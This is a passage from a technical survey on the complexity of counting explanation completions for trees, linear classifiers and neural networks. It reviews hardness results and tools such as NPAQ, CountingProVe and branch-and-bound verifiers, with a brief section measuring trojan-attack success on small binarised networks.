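Detecting unrealistic inputs may be harder than the original task. A small decision tree may be enough to tell images of 0 from images of 1, but distinguishing images of either digit from all other images may require a neural network. Amir and colleagues show what happens when the detector is a neural network.

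| Problem | FBDD alone | FBDD with neural detector | Linear classifier alone | Linear classifier with neural detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a change of at most k features? | polynomial | NP-complete | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason of at most k features? | NP-complete | complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy | polynomial | complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy |
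| Count the changing completions | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |

In every row, the explanation becomes as hard to compute as it is for a neural network without a detector. To count the changing completions of a neural network g, the proof uses a simple decision tree that outputs 1 for x and 0 for every other input. The detector is a network that accepts exactly the inputs on which g's output differs from g(x). Every accepted completion changes the tree's prediction, so the in-distribution changing count for the tree equals the ordinary changing count for g.

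This construction also rules out estimating a share by simple sampling. If we let the detector accept x as well, and g has C changing completions, the realistic preserving share of the tree is 1/(1 + C), which is 1 if C = 0 and at most 1/2 otherwise. Deciding whether C = 0 is coNP-complete for neural networks, so no randomised polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even an additive error below 1/4 unless NP = RP. With uniform completions, sampling easily achieved a small additive error for every model. It fails here because the detector may reject almost every completion generated by coin tosses.

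#### When the detector is no more complex than the classifier

If the detector is also a decision tree, counting stays easy. Amir and colleagues merge the two models into one. If f(x) = 1, the merged model outputs 1 when f does or when the detector rejects the input. If f(x) = 0, it outputs 1 when f does and the detector accepts the input. In both cases, the completions that change the merged model's output are exactly the realistic completions that change f's output. To merge two trees, we attach copies of the detector to the leaves of the classifier and delete branches that contradict earlier tests. The size of the merged tree is at most about the product of the two trees' sizes.

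Amir and colleagues claim the same for all FBDDs, but their proof removes repeated tests one path at a time, which can require exponentially many copies of nodes that several paths share. No other method can avoid this problem unless P = NP. We can show this by starting with a list of requirements and giving every mention of a variable its own feature. One FBDD can check the requirements, because no feature appears in them twice, and another can check that all copies of each variable agree. We use the first as the classifier and the second as the detector, and we explain an input whose copies agree but which violates some requirement. With nothing fixed, the in-distribution changing count is the number of solutions of the original list, which is #P-hard to compute.

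Requiring completions to be realistic makes problems about linear classifiers harder than the table shows. Amir and colleagues prove that finding the smallest realistic change is NP-complete even if the detector is also linear. They use the *subset sum problem*, which asks whether some of a list of whole numbers add up to exactly T. The same idea applies to approximate counting. Let the numbers be the weights of both the classifier and the detector. Let the classifier output 1 when the sum is at least T + 1, and let the detector accept sums of at least T. If every feature of the input is 1 and the numbers add up to more than T, the realistic completions that change the output are exactly the selections that add up to T. Any estimate of their number with a relative error below 100% would show whether there are any. So unless NP = RP, the approximation scheme for linear classifiers has no counterpart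 when completions must be realistic.

All these results assume we already have a detector. Amir and colleagues say building one is difficult in both theory and practice, and they treat the detector as an approximation of the realistic inputs. If the detector wrongly rejects an input, the count omits a change that could really happen.

### Real-valued inputs

Age, income and temperature can take a range of values, not just yes or no. If each of k open features can take any value from 0 to 1, the completions form a k-dimensional cube, and the preserving share is the fraction of the cube's volume where the prediction stays the same.

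Volumes can differ considerably from counts. If the open features of the five-feature classifier can take any value from 0 to 1, the share with output 1 when feature 1 is fixed falls from 0.5 to 0.34. With yes/no features, the weighted sum is always a whole number, and half the completions reach the threshold of 5 and the rest have a sum of at most 4. With real values, about a third of the volume has a sum between 4 and 5, which gives output 0.

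For decision trees, we can easily replace the count with a volume or a probability. A test such as "age below 30" cuts a feature's range in two, so each leaf corresponds to a box whose volume is the product of its side lengths. A path may test one feature several times, but we can combine those tests into a single interval. If the features are independent but not uniform, we multiply the probabilities of the intervals instead.

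The hardness also carries over to neural networks. Given a list of requirements, a network can score "x is true" as x − 1/2 and "x is false" as 1/2 − x, then take the highest score within each requirement and the lowest of these across all requirements. The result is positive exactly when rounding the features to 0 or 1 gives a solution. Inputs with a feature at exactly 1/2 have no volume, so the share of positive inputs is the number of solutions divided by 2^n. The volume is therefore #P-hard to compute exactly and has no FPRAS unless NP = RP.

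A linear classifier can't round its inputs, so it needs a separate proof. Dyer and Frieze showed in 1988 that computing the exact volume of a cube cut by a single linear inequality is #P-hard. The connection with counting is visible in the formula for the part of the cube where a₁y₁ + … + aₖyₖ is at most c:

```
volume = 1/(k! · a₁ · … · aₖ)  ×  sum over all selections S of  (−1)^|S| · max(0, c − size of S)^k
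```

In the example, the sizes are 1, 3, 2 and 1, and c = 3, which gives (81 − 16 − 16 − 1 + 1)/144 = 49/144, or 0.34. Only selections that fit into the knapsack contribute to the sum.

To count the selections that fit, we compute the volume for k + 1 values of c between two neighbouring whole numbers. The volume is a polynomial in c on this interval, so these values determine its coefficients. Apart from the known factor in front, the leading coefficient is the number of fitting selections with an even number of items minus the number with an odd number. To separate the two, we add the same very large number M to every size. With capacity jM + c, every selection of fewer than j items fits, and a selection of exactly j items fits only if it originally fitted into c. We know the contribution of the smaller selections, so we can subtract it to find how many selections of j items fit. Adding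 these numbers for every j gives the full count.

Approximation is easier for real values than for yes/no features. Dyer, Frieze and Kannan gave an FPRAS in 1991 for the volume of any convex region, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. A linear classifier cuts the cube into two convex parts. If we add a linear detector, the realistic changes still form a convex region, so we can estimate their volume to any relative error, whereas the same combination is NP-hard to approximate with yes/no features.

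In their 2024 paper on local and global explanations, Bassan and colleagues write that many of their complexity results also hold for real-valued inputs. Amir and colleagues say the same of many of their findings, but warn that their general completeness proof relies on the number of possible inputs being finite.

### Uniform or realistic completions?

Amir and colleagues argue that explanations should take the distribution of inputs into account, because unrealistic inputs can make explanations biased and unhelpful. For example, an explanation that depends on how the model treats judges under 16 doesn't help someone who was refused a loan. The problem is worse for images, where a share that counts all completions equally mostly describes how the model classifies noise.

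The best argument for uniform counting is that it tests the model separately from the data. Suppose a lender's model uses postcode and ignores ethnicity, but the two are closely related among applicants. If we fix only ethnicity, the realistic share may be close to 1, because ethnicity nearly determines postcode, while the uniform share is the same as when nothing is fixed. An auditor needs the uniform share to find out whether the model uses ethnicity, and the realistic share to find out whether ethnicity predicts the outcome.

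Uniform counting also includes inputs that nobody has submitted yet. A dataset of past customers may contain none of the combinations that a fraudster would try, and the population may change after the model goes into use. Two auditors who count uniformly will get the same number, which may not happen if each trains their own detector.

Unequal probabilities don't affect whether certain features guarantee a prediction, as long as every completion has some chance of occurring. If even one completion changes the prediction, the weighted share that preserves it is below 1. But a dataset or a detector can exclude that completion altogether, so the guarantee then depends on the quality of the data or the detector.

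Realistic weights are better for explaining a decision to the person affected, and we can often approximate them with little computation by treating the features as independent and using their observed frequencies. If 20% of people are under 16 and one person in a thousand is a judge, judges under 16 get a weight of 0.02% instead of the uniform 25%. On a decision tree, this takes no longer than uniform counting.

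## What have counting tools achieved on trained models?

Since about 2019, researchers have used small trained networks to test whether counting is easier in practice than the worst-case results suggest. The early experiments give all completions equal weight and mostly use *binarised* networks, whose weights and hidden-neuron outputs are all −1 or 1.

### Checking the rules that Anchors produces

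Anchors estimates the precision of each rule it produces. In *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting* (2019), Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues compared these estimates with the precision computed by counting. They trained binarised networks with three hidden blocks and about 25 neurons per layer on three public datasets. The networks predict whether an adult earns more than $50,000 a year, whether a loan request on the Lending Club website succeeds, and whether a released prisoner reoffends.

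For each rule, a logical formula combined the network, the rule and the conditions for a valid input. The counter ApproxMC then estimated how many valid inputs match the rule and how many of those leave the prediction unchanged. The preserving share is the second count divided by the first.

Anchors reported an average precision above 0.99 on every dataset. The table shows the average gap between the reported precision and the precision computed by counting, for 300 inputs per dataset. For the last column, Narodytska and colleagues counted only inputs that differ from the original in at most half of the features outside the rule.

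| Dataset | Variables in the formula | Gap, all valid inputs | Gap, inputs near the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 50,000 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| lending | 21,000 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| recidivism | 75,000 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

On the adult dataset, rules that Anchors rated at 99% held for only about 65% of the valid completions. None of the six averages reached the target of 0.95.

The formal guarantee is too weak to support this conclusion by itself. With the settings used here, ApproxMC's estimate is guaranteed to be within a factor of 1.8 of the true count with probability at least 80%. A ratio of two such estimates could be off by a factor of 3.24, so an estimate of 0.65 doesn't rule out a true share of 0.99. Narodytska and colleagues rely instead on earlier tests of the counter, in which the error was around 4%.

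They also acknowledge that sampling can measure the share very efficiently when all valid inputs are allowed. They chose a counter because sampling fails if hardly any random input meets the constraints. But sampling would have worked even for the inputs near the original, because a small table like the one for knapsack would be enough to draw them uniformly.

Part of the gap may arise because the count gives every valid input the same weight, while Anchors fills in the open features with values from recorded data. However, *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (2021) found a similar problem using the same-decision probability, which can weight completions by how likely they are. On black-and-white images of the digits 3 and 5, its sampled estimates of this probability for Anchors' rules fell well below 0.95, and it calls the rules "quite overconfident".

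### Encoding a binarised network as a formula

Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications*, built a tool called NPAQ that handles larger binarised networks. It first simplifies each neuron. In their example, a neuron has three inputs with weight 1 and a bias of −2, followed by a rescaling step that training has set. The neuron outputs 1 under this condition:

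```
(x1 + x2 + x3 − 2 + 0.37) · 0.8 + 2 ≥ 0
x1 + x2 + x3 ≥ −0.87       after moving the constants to the right
b1 + b2 + b3 ≥ 1.065       with x = 2b − 1, so that b is 0 or 1
b1 + b2 + b3 ≥ 2           because the left side is a whole number
```

The neuron's condition no longer involves real numbers, and the neuron now checks whether at least two of its three inputs are 1. Every neuron with weights of −1 and 1 reduces to a similar condition, with some inputs negated.

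NPAQ then writes "at least c of these bits are 1" as a sorting network, a circuit that puts the 1s before the 0s. The condition holds exactly when the sorted bit in position c is 1. The circuit's building block takes two bits and outputs "at least one is 1" and "both are 1", which a few short requirements can express. The whole formula grows in proportion to the size of the network, and NPAQ produces it in about a minute.

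The sorting network adds variables, and these can distort the count. If the condition is that two bits are both 1, the compact encoding lets the output "at least one is 1" take either value, so the only input that meets the condition appears as two solutions. NPAQ avoids this with *projected counting*, which counts each setting of the input variables once, however many solutions it has. The count is correct if every input with the property extends to some solution and every solution contains such an input. Baluta and colleagues prove that both requirements still hold when we join the formulas for separate neurons, so they can encode the network piece by piece.

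### Robustness, trojans and fairness

Baluta and colleagues trained 84 binarised networks with one to three hidden layers and between 6,280 and 51,410 parameters. Some classified handwritten digits from 10 × 10 black-and-white images, and others predicted income from 66 yes/no features of census records. The researchers encoded their questions about these networks as 1,056 formulas, the largest with about 3.5 million variables. NPAQ solved 1,025 of them (97.1%) within 24 hours each, using one processor core and the same loose tolerance as in the Anchors study.

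#### Robustness

One study took 30 images and counted how many images near each one get a different prediction. The table shows the average shares for one network of each size.

| Neurons in hidden layers | Test accuracy | Share with up to 2 pixels flipped | Share with 5 pixels flipped | Unsolved at 5 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 76% | 11.1% | 22.3% | 0 of 30 |
| 50, 20 | 79% | 15.6% | 27.9% | 0 of 30 |
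| 100, 50 | 80% | 10.3% | 24.0% | 4 of 30 |
| 200, 100, 100 | 88% | 13.2% | 38.7% | 17 of 30 |

The most accurate network seems to be the least robust at five pixels, but its average covers only the 13 images that NPAQ could solve.

These questions could have been answered without a counting tool, by running the network on every image. Only 5,051 images are within two pixel flips of a given image, and about 75 million differ from it in exactly five pixels. At a billion simple operations per second, running the largest network on all 75 million would take about an hour and give the exact count, whereas NPAQ failed to finish 17 of these cases in 24 hours.

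Baluta and colleagues also tested two defences that train a network on adversarial images. In 11 of 16 comparisons, they estimated that the defended network had more adversarial images within two flips than the original. The largest difference was a factor of 1.9. If both estimates can be off by a factor of 1.8, the guarantee is too loose to establish which network has more in any of the 16 comparisons. Checking all 5,051 images within two flips would establish it.

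#### Trojans

A *trojan attack* trains a network to give an attacker's chosen label whenever a certain pattern appears in the input. Measuring how well an attack works can be treated as a CountCompletions problem on the trained network. NPAQ fixes the pattern's pixels, leaves the other 96 open, and counts how many of the 2^96 completions get the chosen label.

The counts often differed sharply from tests on real images. One network gave the attacker's label to 82.5% of test images with the pattern but to only 0.82% of all completions. Choosing the best of three training stages by count gave the same result as choosing by test images for only ten of 20 attacks. An attacker would care more about the test images, since nearly all of the 2^96 completions look like noise.

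Sampling would have been enough here too. The smallest reported share is 0.15%, and about 740,000 random completions would estimate it to within 10% of its value with 95% confidence. Sampling them would take less than a minute at a billion operations per second.

#### Fairness

Baluta and colleagues counted the inputs to the census networks whose prediction changes when only marital status, gender or race changes. On average, these made up 19% of inputs. The direction of the change varied between networks trained on the same data. In the network with a single hidden layer of 100 neurons, changing gender from female to male raised the predicted income for 9.1% of inputs and lowered it for 2.1%. In the largest network, the same change raised it for 5.8% and lowered it for 10.2%.

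The estimates can be checked against each other, because NPAQ separately estimated the shares of inputs whose prediction rises, falls and stays the same for each network and feature. The three shares should add up to 100%. Their totals range from 98.4% to 103.1%, so the real errors are probably much smaller than the guarantee allows. Tightening the tolerance from 80% to 10% changed the estimates for three of these questions by at most about a tenth, but raised the running time from under half an hour to between three and nine hours.

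NPAQ has an advantage over sampling when changes are extremely rare. Its running time hardly depended on the size of the count, and it can prove that a count is zero. Most of the published results involve shares too large for this advantage to matter.

### Faster counters for binarised networks

NPAQ is no longer the best tool for these networks. *BDD4BNN* compiles the network into a decision diagram and gets exact counts instead of estimates. The paper compares the two tools on 115 robustness questions that NPAQ could solve. Building the diagram took most of BDD4BNN's time, and the remaining steps usually took less than ten seconds.

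*Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025) uses approximate counting again, but without the sorting networks. Its counter, ApproxMC-BNN, handles conditions such as "at least 2 of these 3 bits" directly, without adding variables to the formula, which makes counting much more efficient. It also produces a certificate that a separate program can check. An approximate counter calls a solver many times, and without such a check, a mistake in one call could spoil the estimate unnoticed.

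### Splitting the input space of ReLU networks

Most neural networks use real-valued weights and inputs. Many use *ReLU* neurons, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. To count completions for such networks, we can divide the input space into boxes and look for boxes in which the network assigns every input the same class.

Interval bounds are a quick way to test a box of inputs. Suppose a network has two inputs, x and y, each between 0 and 1, and a ReLU neuron applied to x − y. The output is the neuron's value minus 0.5, and an output above 0 violates a safety property. We replace each input with its range and compute a range for the output.

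| Box | Range of x − y | Range of output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| x and y from 0 to 1 | −1 to 1 | −0.5 to 0.5 | undecided, so split x |
| x from 0 to 0.5, y from 0 to 1 | −1 to 0.5 | −0.5 to 0 | no violations |
| x from 0.5 to 1, y from 0 to 1 | −0.5 to 1 | −0.5 to 0.5 | undecided, so split y |
| x from 0.5 to 1, y from 0.5 to 1 | −0.5 to 0.5 | −0.5 to 0 | no violations |
| x from 0.5 to 1, y from 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1 | −0.5 to 0.5 | undecided |

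After two splits, only a quarter of the square is undecided, so the share of violations is between 0 and 1/4. The true value is 1/8, and further splits bring the bounds closer to it.

Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, turned this idea into an exact counter. It uses a verifier to check whether each box contains violations, non-violations or both, and halves any box that contains both. The researchers round inputs to a fixed number of decimals, because a slanted boundary like the one in the example would otherwise need infinitely many boxes.

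#### A randomised lower bound

Because exact counting quickly became too slow, Marzari and colleagues also proposed a randomised method, *CountingProVe*:

1. Sample some violations in the current box and cut the box at their median, so that about half lie on each side.
2. Toss a coin to choose a side and discard the other.
3. Repeat until the remaining box is small enough to count exactly.
4. After s cuts, multiply the number of violations left by 2^s, then divide by 2^β, where β is a small safety margin.

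Each violation survives all s coin tosses with probability 1/2^s, so the expected result before the division in step 4 is the true count, however uneven the cuts are. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity exceeds 2^β times its average with probability at most 2^−β, so the final result is too high with at most that probability. If we run the method t times and keep the lowest result, it is too high only if all t results are, which has probability at most 2^(−βt). With β = 0.02 and t = 350, this bound is 2^−7, or about 0.8%. Running the method on the inputs that don't violate the property gives an upper bound on the violations in the same way.

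The guarantee does not limit how far apart the two bounds can be. For a network with a true share of 55.2%, the settings above gave an interval from 54.1% to 57.5% in 34 minutes. With β = 1.5 and t = 5, the run took 32 seconds at the same confidence, but the interval widened to between 19.4% and 84.4%.

#### Speed compared with exact counting and sampling

Marzari and colleagues tested both methods on seven networks, each with two hidden layers of 32 neurons. They also used ACAS Xu, a standard benchmark of 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons. Its property φ2 requires that "clear of conflict" never receive the highest score when the intruding aircraft is distant and much slower.

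| Network | Inputs | Exact counter | CountingProVe | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 32 | 2 | 55.2% in 196 min | 54.1% to 57.5% | 34 min |
| 2 layers of 32 | 5 | unfinished after 24 h | 48.6% to 52.2% | 124 min |
| 2 layers of 32 | 10 | unfinished after 24 h | 74.3% to 77.2% | 300 min |
| ACAS Xu 2.7 | 5 | unfinished after 24 h | 2.4% to 5.2% | 240 min |

CountingProVe is clearly faster than the exact counter, but it compares less well with plain sampling. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 11,800 random inputs give an interval three percentage points wide with 99% confidence, and a network of this size can classify them in well under a minute. CountingProVe uses up to 3 million samples just to decide where to make a cut.

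CountingProVe's upper bounds are also loose for property φ3. All 45 networks satisfy the property, so the true share of violations is 0, but the bounds for the five networks reported were between 2.3% and 2.9%. If 11,800 random inputs contained no violation, we could put the share below 0.04% with 99% confidence.

Splitting is more useful if we also want to know where the violations are. Marzari and colleagues suggest using a list of unsafe inputs to block dangerous actions or to train the network further.

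#### Newer bounds on the same benchmark

*Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) repeated the φ2 experiment on three ACAS Xu networks. Its method keeps splitting undecided boxes and reports bounds that are guaranteed to hold whenever it is stopped. Within an hour, the bounds were less than 0.7 percentage points apart. A newer exact counter, ProVe_SLR, also finished on these networks, but it needed at least four hours. Both results improve on those from 2023, when the older exact counter had not finished after 24 hours.

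The benchmark has hardly grown. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) still tests its probability bounds on ACAS Xu, which has five inputs and 300 hidden neurons, and reports that a competing tool timed out on all of these tests.

### Weaker guarantees for larger networks

Sampling only requires running a network, so we can apply it to networks too large for exact bounds. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023) combines sampling with splitting in a method called ε-ProVe. The method uses samples to decide which boxes are safe and guarantees, with a chosen confidence, that at most a small fraction of the points in those boxes are violations.

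If 4,603 samples from one box contain no violations, we can conclude with 99% confidence that at most 1 in 1,000 points in the box are violations. For 10,000 boxes, we need about 13,800 samples per box to be 99% confident that this bound holds for all of them at once. Each sample takes longer on a larger network, and the number of boxes can become enormous when there are many inputs. For example, halving the range of each of 100 pixels gives 2^100 boxes.

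In the 2024 comparison, ε-ProVe took at least 57 seconds to find an upper bound with 99.9% confidence. In two of three cases, the branch-and-bound method found a tighter, certain bound within 10 seconds. There is therefore little reason to accept 99.9% confidence instead of certainty on networks this small.

*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) applies a similar compromise to the bounds on individual neurons. Worst-case bounds get looser from layer to layer, so the method replaces them with tighter ones that hold with a chosen confidence for a chosen share of inputs. This helps verify that a network is robust but doesn't count the exceptions.

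### Tree ensembles and transformers

A boosted-tree model's output depends on the sum of one leaf value from each tree. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (2026) counts the inputs for which a small change moves this sum by at least a given amount. In its experiments, the change is one bit and the amount is 2. The paper compares its method, which treats the ensemble in parts, with three others. Two encode the question as a formula, one for the exact counter Ganak and one for ApproxMC. The third compiles all the trees into a single decision diagram whose end nodes hold numbers.

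For ten trees with 100 leaves each, a single diagram may have to distinguish up to 10^20 combinations of leaves, although many are contradictory or give the same sum. The experiments round the leaf values to three decimals, and each further decimal would add more than three binary digits to every number in the formula.

No one appears to have used counting tools on transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) checks whether any small change to an input makes a transformer's output violate a condition, and how large the changes can get before one does. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) studies transformers that can be rewritten as short programs for tasks such as sorting or matching brackets. It translates the programs into constraints for the solver Z3,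 which searches for an input of a given length that the program gets wrong. Since there are finitely many inputs of each length, a counter could in principle use the same constraints to compute how many the program gets wrong.

### Which models exhaust the counters first?

The table compares the main results for neural networks.

| Study | Largest network | Inputs | Guarantee | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
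| Narodytska and colleagues | binarised, about 25 neurons per layer | 12 categorical features (adult) | factor of 1.8, 80% confidence | not reported |
| Baluta and colleagues | binarised, 400 hidden neurons | 100 pixels | factor of 1.8, 80% confidence | 97.1% of formulas within 24 h |
| Marzari and colleagues, exact | ReLU, 64 hidden neurons | 2 | exact | 3.3 to 3.9 h |
| Marzari and colleagues, CountingProVe | ReLU, 300 hidden neurons | 5 | 99% confidence for each bound | about 4 h |
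| *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems* | ReLU, 300 hidden neurons | 5 | certain bounds, under 0.7 points apart | within 1 h |

None of these studies varies width, weight precision and the number of trees on the same task, so we can only infer from separate experiments which of the three matters most.

Weight precision is probably the first obstacle for methods that translate a network into a formula or diagram. NPAQ could handle tens of thousands of parameters because weights of −1 and 1 turn each neuron into a simple count of bits. With five-digit weights, Shi and colleagues ran out of memory compiling a single neuron with 256 inputs. The next obstacle is size, since 27 of NPAQ's 31 failures involved the largest architecture. Baluta and colleagues attribute these failures to depth, but that architecture was also the widest.

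The number of inputs is the main obstacle for methods that split the input space of ReLU networks. With two layers of 32 neurons, the exact counter took under four hours for two inputs and more than 24 hours for five. For tree ensembles, the main obstacle is the number of trees, since each additional tree can multiply the number of leaf combinations by its number of leaves.

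## Does hard counting make a model less interpretable?

People often say that decision trees and linear models are easier to interpret than neural networks, usually without defining "interpret". Barceló and colleagues proposed a definition based on how hard it is to compute the answer to a query, such as counting completions. The class of models for which this is easier is the more interpretable one for that query.

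Model class A is *strictly more c-interpretable* than model class B if the query on A belongs to one complexity class, the query on B is hard for another, and the first is strictly smaller than the second. The "c" stands for complexity. The comparisons rely on unproved assumptions such as P ≠ NP.

| Query | FBDD | Linear classifier | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can at most k flips change the prediction? | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
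| Is this set a sufficient reason? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k features? | NP-complete | polynomial | complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy |
| How many completions are positive? | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The first row shows how such results arise. On an FBDD, we work upwards from the outputs and store at each node the fewest flips needed to reach a different prediction. Following the edge for the input's actual value adds no flips, and following the other edge adds one. But we can also build a neural network that computes whether a set of points in a graph touches every line. If the input is the empty set, the fewest flips that change the output equal the size of the smallest set that touches every line, which is NP-hard to find.

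Networks do worse than FBDDs in every row, which matches common opinion. FBDDs and linear classifiers can't be clearly ranked, because FBDDs are better for counting and linear classifiers are better for finding the smallest sufficient reason.

### Linear classifiers and networks tie at counting

Counting is the only one of the four queries that doesn't separate linear classifiers from networks. Barceló and colleagues find a difference under two conditions. If all weights are small whole numbers, the knapsack table counts a linear classifier's completions in polynomial time, but counting stays #P-complete for networks because their logic gates need only small weights. If a small relative error is acceptable, a polynomial-time scheme approximates the count for linear classifiers, but no such scheme exists for networks unless NP = RP.

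A third version of the query, which allows an additive error of 0.01, removes the difference again. Sampling then works for all three classes and needs the same number of runs for each, so the ranking of the classes depends on how precise the answer must be.

### Averaging over all inputs doesn't make counting easier

These queries all concern a single input. In their 2024 paper on local and global explanations, Bassan and colleagues also study queries about the whole classifier. For example, a *global sufficient reason* is a set of features that is a sufficient reason for every input. The table compares the local and global versions.

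| Query | Tree, one input | Tree, all inputs | Linear, one input | Linear, all inputs | Network, one input | Network, all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set sufficient? | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Are some k features sufficient? | NP-complete | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete | second level | coNP-complete |
| Is this feature in every sufficient reason? | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
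| What is the preserving share? | polynomial | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The second row changes the most. A single input can have exponentially many minimal sufficient reasons, but a classifier has only one minimal global sufficient reason, the set of all features that can affect the output. We can find this set by testing each feature separately instead of searching through sets of features, which makes the global query easier than the local one for trees and networks.

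The global version of this query is harder for linear classifiers than for trees, although the local version is easier. Even testing whether one feature can affect a linear classifier's output is hard. Suppose one feature has weight 1/2, the other weights are positive whole numbers, and the threshold is T + 1/4. The first feature can affect the output exactly when some of the other weights add up to T, and deciding whether any do is the subset sum problem.

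Counting doesn't require a search through sets, so a global version has no such search to avoid, and its average still includes the count. When no features are fixed, the completions of any input are all the inputs, so the global share is the fraction of pairs of inputs that get the same label. The five-feature classifier has 8 positive and 24 negative inputs, so 8² + 24² = 640 of the 32² = 1,024 pairs agree, which gives the global share of 0.625 found earlier.

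We can also go backwards. If we know only that 640 pairs agree, we look for two numbers that add up to 32 and whose squares add up to 640:

```
16 ± √(640/2 − 16²) = 16 ± 8, so the numbers are 8 and 24
```

This doesn't show which of the two is the positive count. Bassan and colleagues identify it by adding a feature with a large weight. In the example, a sixth feature of weight 9 is enough, because the other five features never add up to less than −4. All 32 inputs with the new feature at 1 are then positive, so the positive inputs must be the larger group. There are now 2,176 agreeing pairs, which gives groups of 40 and 24, so the original positive count is 40 − 32 = 8. A fast method for global shares would therefore also give a fast way to count the completions of any linear classifier.

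Bassan and colleagues claim the polynomial results for all FBDDs, but their algorithms go through pairs of leaves and assume that only one path leads to each leaf, as in a tree. Global counting on FBDDs is harder than local counting, because no polynomial-time algorithm can do it unless every #P function has one. The proof uses the FBDD classifier and FBDD detector from the earlier hardness argument, where the inputs that both accept correspond to the solutions of a list of requirements. A new feature at the top chooses between the two diagrams, and the result is still an FBDD. If only the new feature is open, an input's share is 1 when the two diagrams agree on it and 1/2 when they don't, so the global share gives the number of inputs they agree on. Combined with the positive counts of the two diagrams, which are easy to compute, this gives the number of inputs that both accept.

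### Objections to the definition

NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the 2020 paper by Barceló and colleagues, published its reviews. One reviewer objected that the paper links interpretability to complexity "by definition", without examining whether the link is adequate, and that interpretability is subjective. Another reviewer found it unsurprising that networks were harder.

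A linear classifier is a neural network without hidden layers, and we can rewrite any FBDD as a network of similar size. So any query about what a model computes is at least as hard for networks as for linear classifiers and FBDDs. A definition that ranks models by the difficulty of such queries could never rank networks as more interpretable. Its agreement with the common opinion that networks are less interpretable is therefore weaker evidence for the definition than it seems. The results do add that queries are often strictly harder for networks, though exact counting is equally hard for networks and linear classifiers.

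Computation time also doesn't measure how well a person can understand a model. A program can quickly count completions on a decision tree with a million leaves, but nobody can read such a tree. The five-feature linear classifier belongs to a class for which counting is #P-complete, yet we counted its completions by hand. Complexity classes describe how running time grows with the size of the model, so we can't use them to judge whether one particular model is easy to understand.

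Barceló and colleagues describe their work as a study of how a formal notion of interpretability correlates with folk wisdom about a subjective one, and they don't claim that their notion is definitive. But folk wisdom is only what people believe about these models. Checking whether the formal notion matches how well people understand models would require testing how well they predict or correct models of each class, and the paper contains no such experiment.

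#### The choice of query

The results table shows that the ranking depends on the query, which Barceló and colleagues list as a limitation. A reviewer doubted in particular whether the smallest sufficient reason is a good measure, since an explanation need not be the shortest one. The reviewer's example was a rule set whose rules only require features to be 1. Many people would find this model easy to interpret, but how hard it is to explain by this measure depends on its output. If an input gets label 1, its smallest sufficient reason is the shortest rule it matches, which is easy to find. If it gets label 0, a sufficient reason must include a 0 from every rule, and finding the fewest zeros that do this is NP-hard.

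#### Worst cases and trained models

Barceló and colleagues also list their focus on the worst case as a limitation. Experiments with trained models support this concern. Shi and colleagues could compile a small network for fast counting but could not do the same for one linear neuron with five-digit weights, though most people would expect the linear model to be easier.

#### What hardness does tell us

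Complexity results are more convincing as claims about explanation tools than as claims about understanding. If a query is hard for a class of models, no tool can be guaranteed to answer it quickly and correctly for every model in the class, so users have to rely on heuristics, which can be wrong. For example, the rules from Anchors often held for far fewer inputs than reported.

For such tools, how hard a count is to estimate matters more than how hard it is to compute exactly, so linear classifiers do better than networks.

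A user who wants an explanation also doesn't have to do the computation. In *Foundations of Languages for Interpretability and Bias Detection*, Barceló and colleagues suggest *interactive proofs*, in which a company with powerful computers answers a series of questions from the user's ordinary computer. A false answer would almost certainly fail the user's checks. Such proofs exist for every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, including exact counting, but the company still has to find the count first.

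### Depth affects minimum change, not exact counting

One reply to the worst-case objection is to look for the properties that make a query hard. *Parameterised complexity* does this by treating one number, the parameter, separately from the size of the input.

Two graph problems show the difference. An algorithm can find k points that touch every line in time proportional to 2^k times the size of the graph. For k = 10 this is about a thousand times the graph's size, which is manageable. To find k points that are all joined to each other, we could try every set of k points, but a graph with 1,000 points has about 10^23 sets of ten. Most experts believe that no algorithm for this problem can make the explosive growth in running time depend only on k. Both problems are NP-complete, so the ordinary complexity classes don't distinguish them.

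Barceló and colleagues use this approach to compare shallow and deep networks. Their other hardness results already hold for networks with a few layers, so they can't show that depth matters. They take the minimum-change query, with the number of flips as the parameter, and place it in a hierarchy of classes called W(Maj)[1], W(Maj)[2] and so on. These classes correspond to circuits of increasing depth whose gates output the majority value of their inputs.

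The query is in W(Maj)[10] for 6-layer networks and W(Maj)[11]-hard for 36-layer networks. If each class in the hierarchy is strictly larger than the one before, which nobody has proved, 6-layer networks are more interpretable than 36-layer networks for this query. The result applies to networks whose weights have few digits, and it doesn't distinguish 6-layer networks from 12-layer ones.

Exact counting is #P-complete even for networks with no hidden layers, and it stays in #P however many layers we add, so depth doesn't change its complexity class. The number of open features, k, matters more. We can count exactly by running any model on all 2^k completions, which is easy when k is small.

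### Languages that replace single queries

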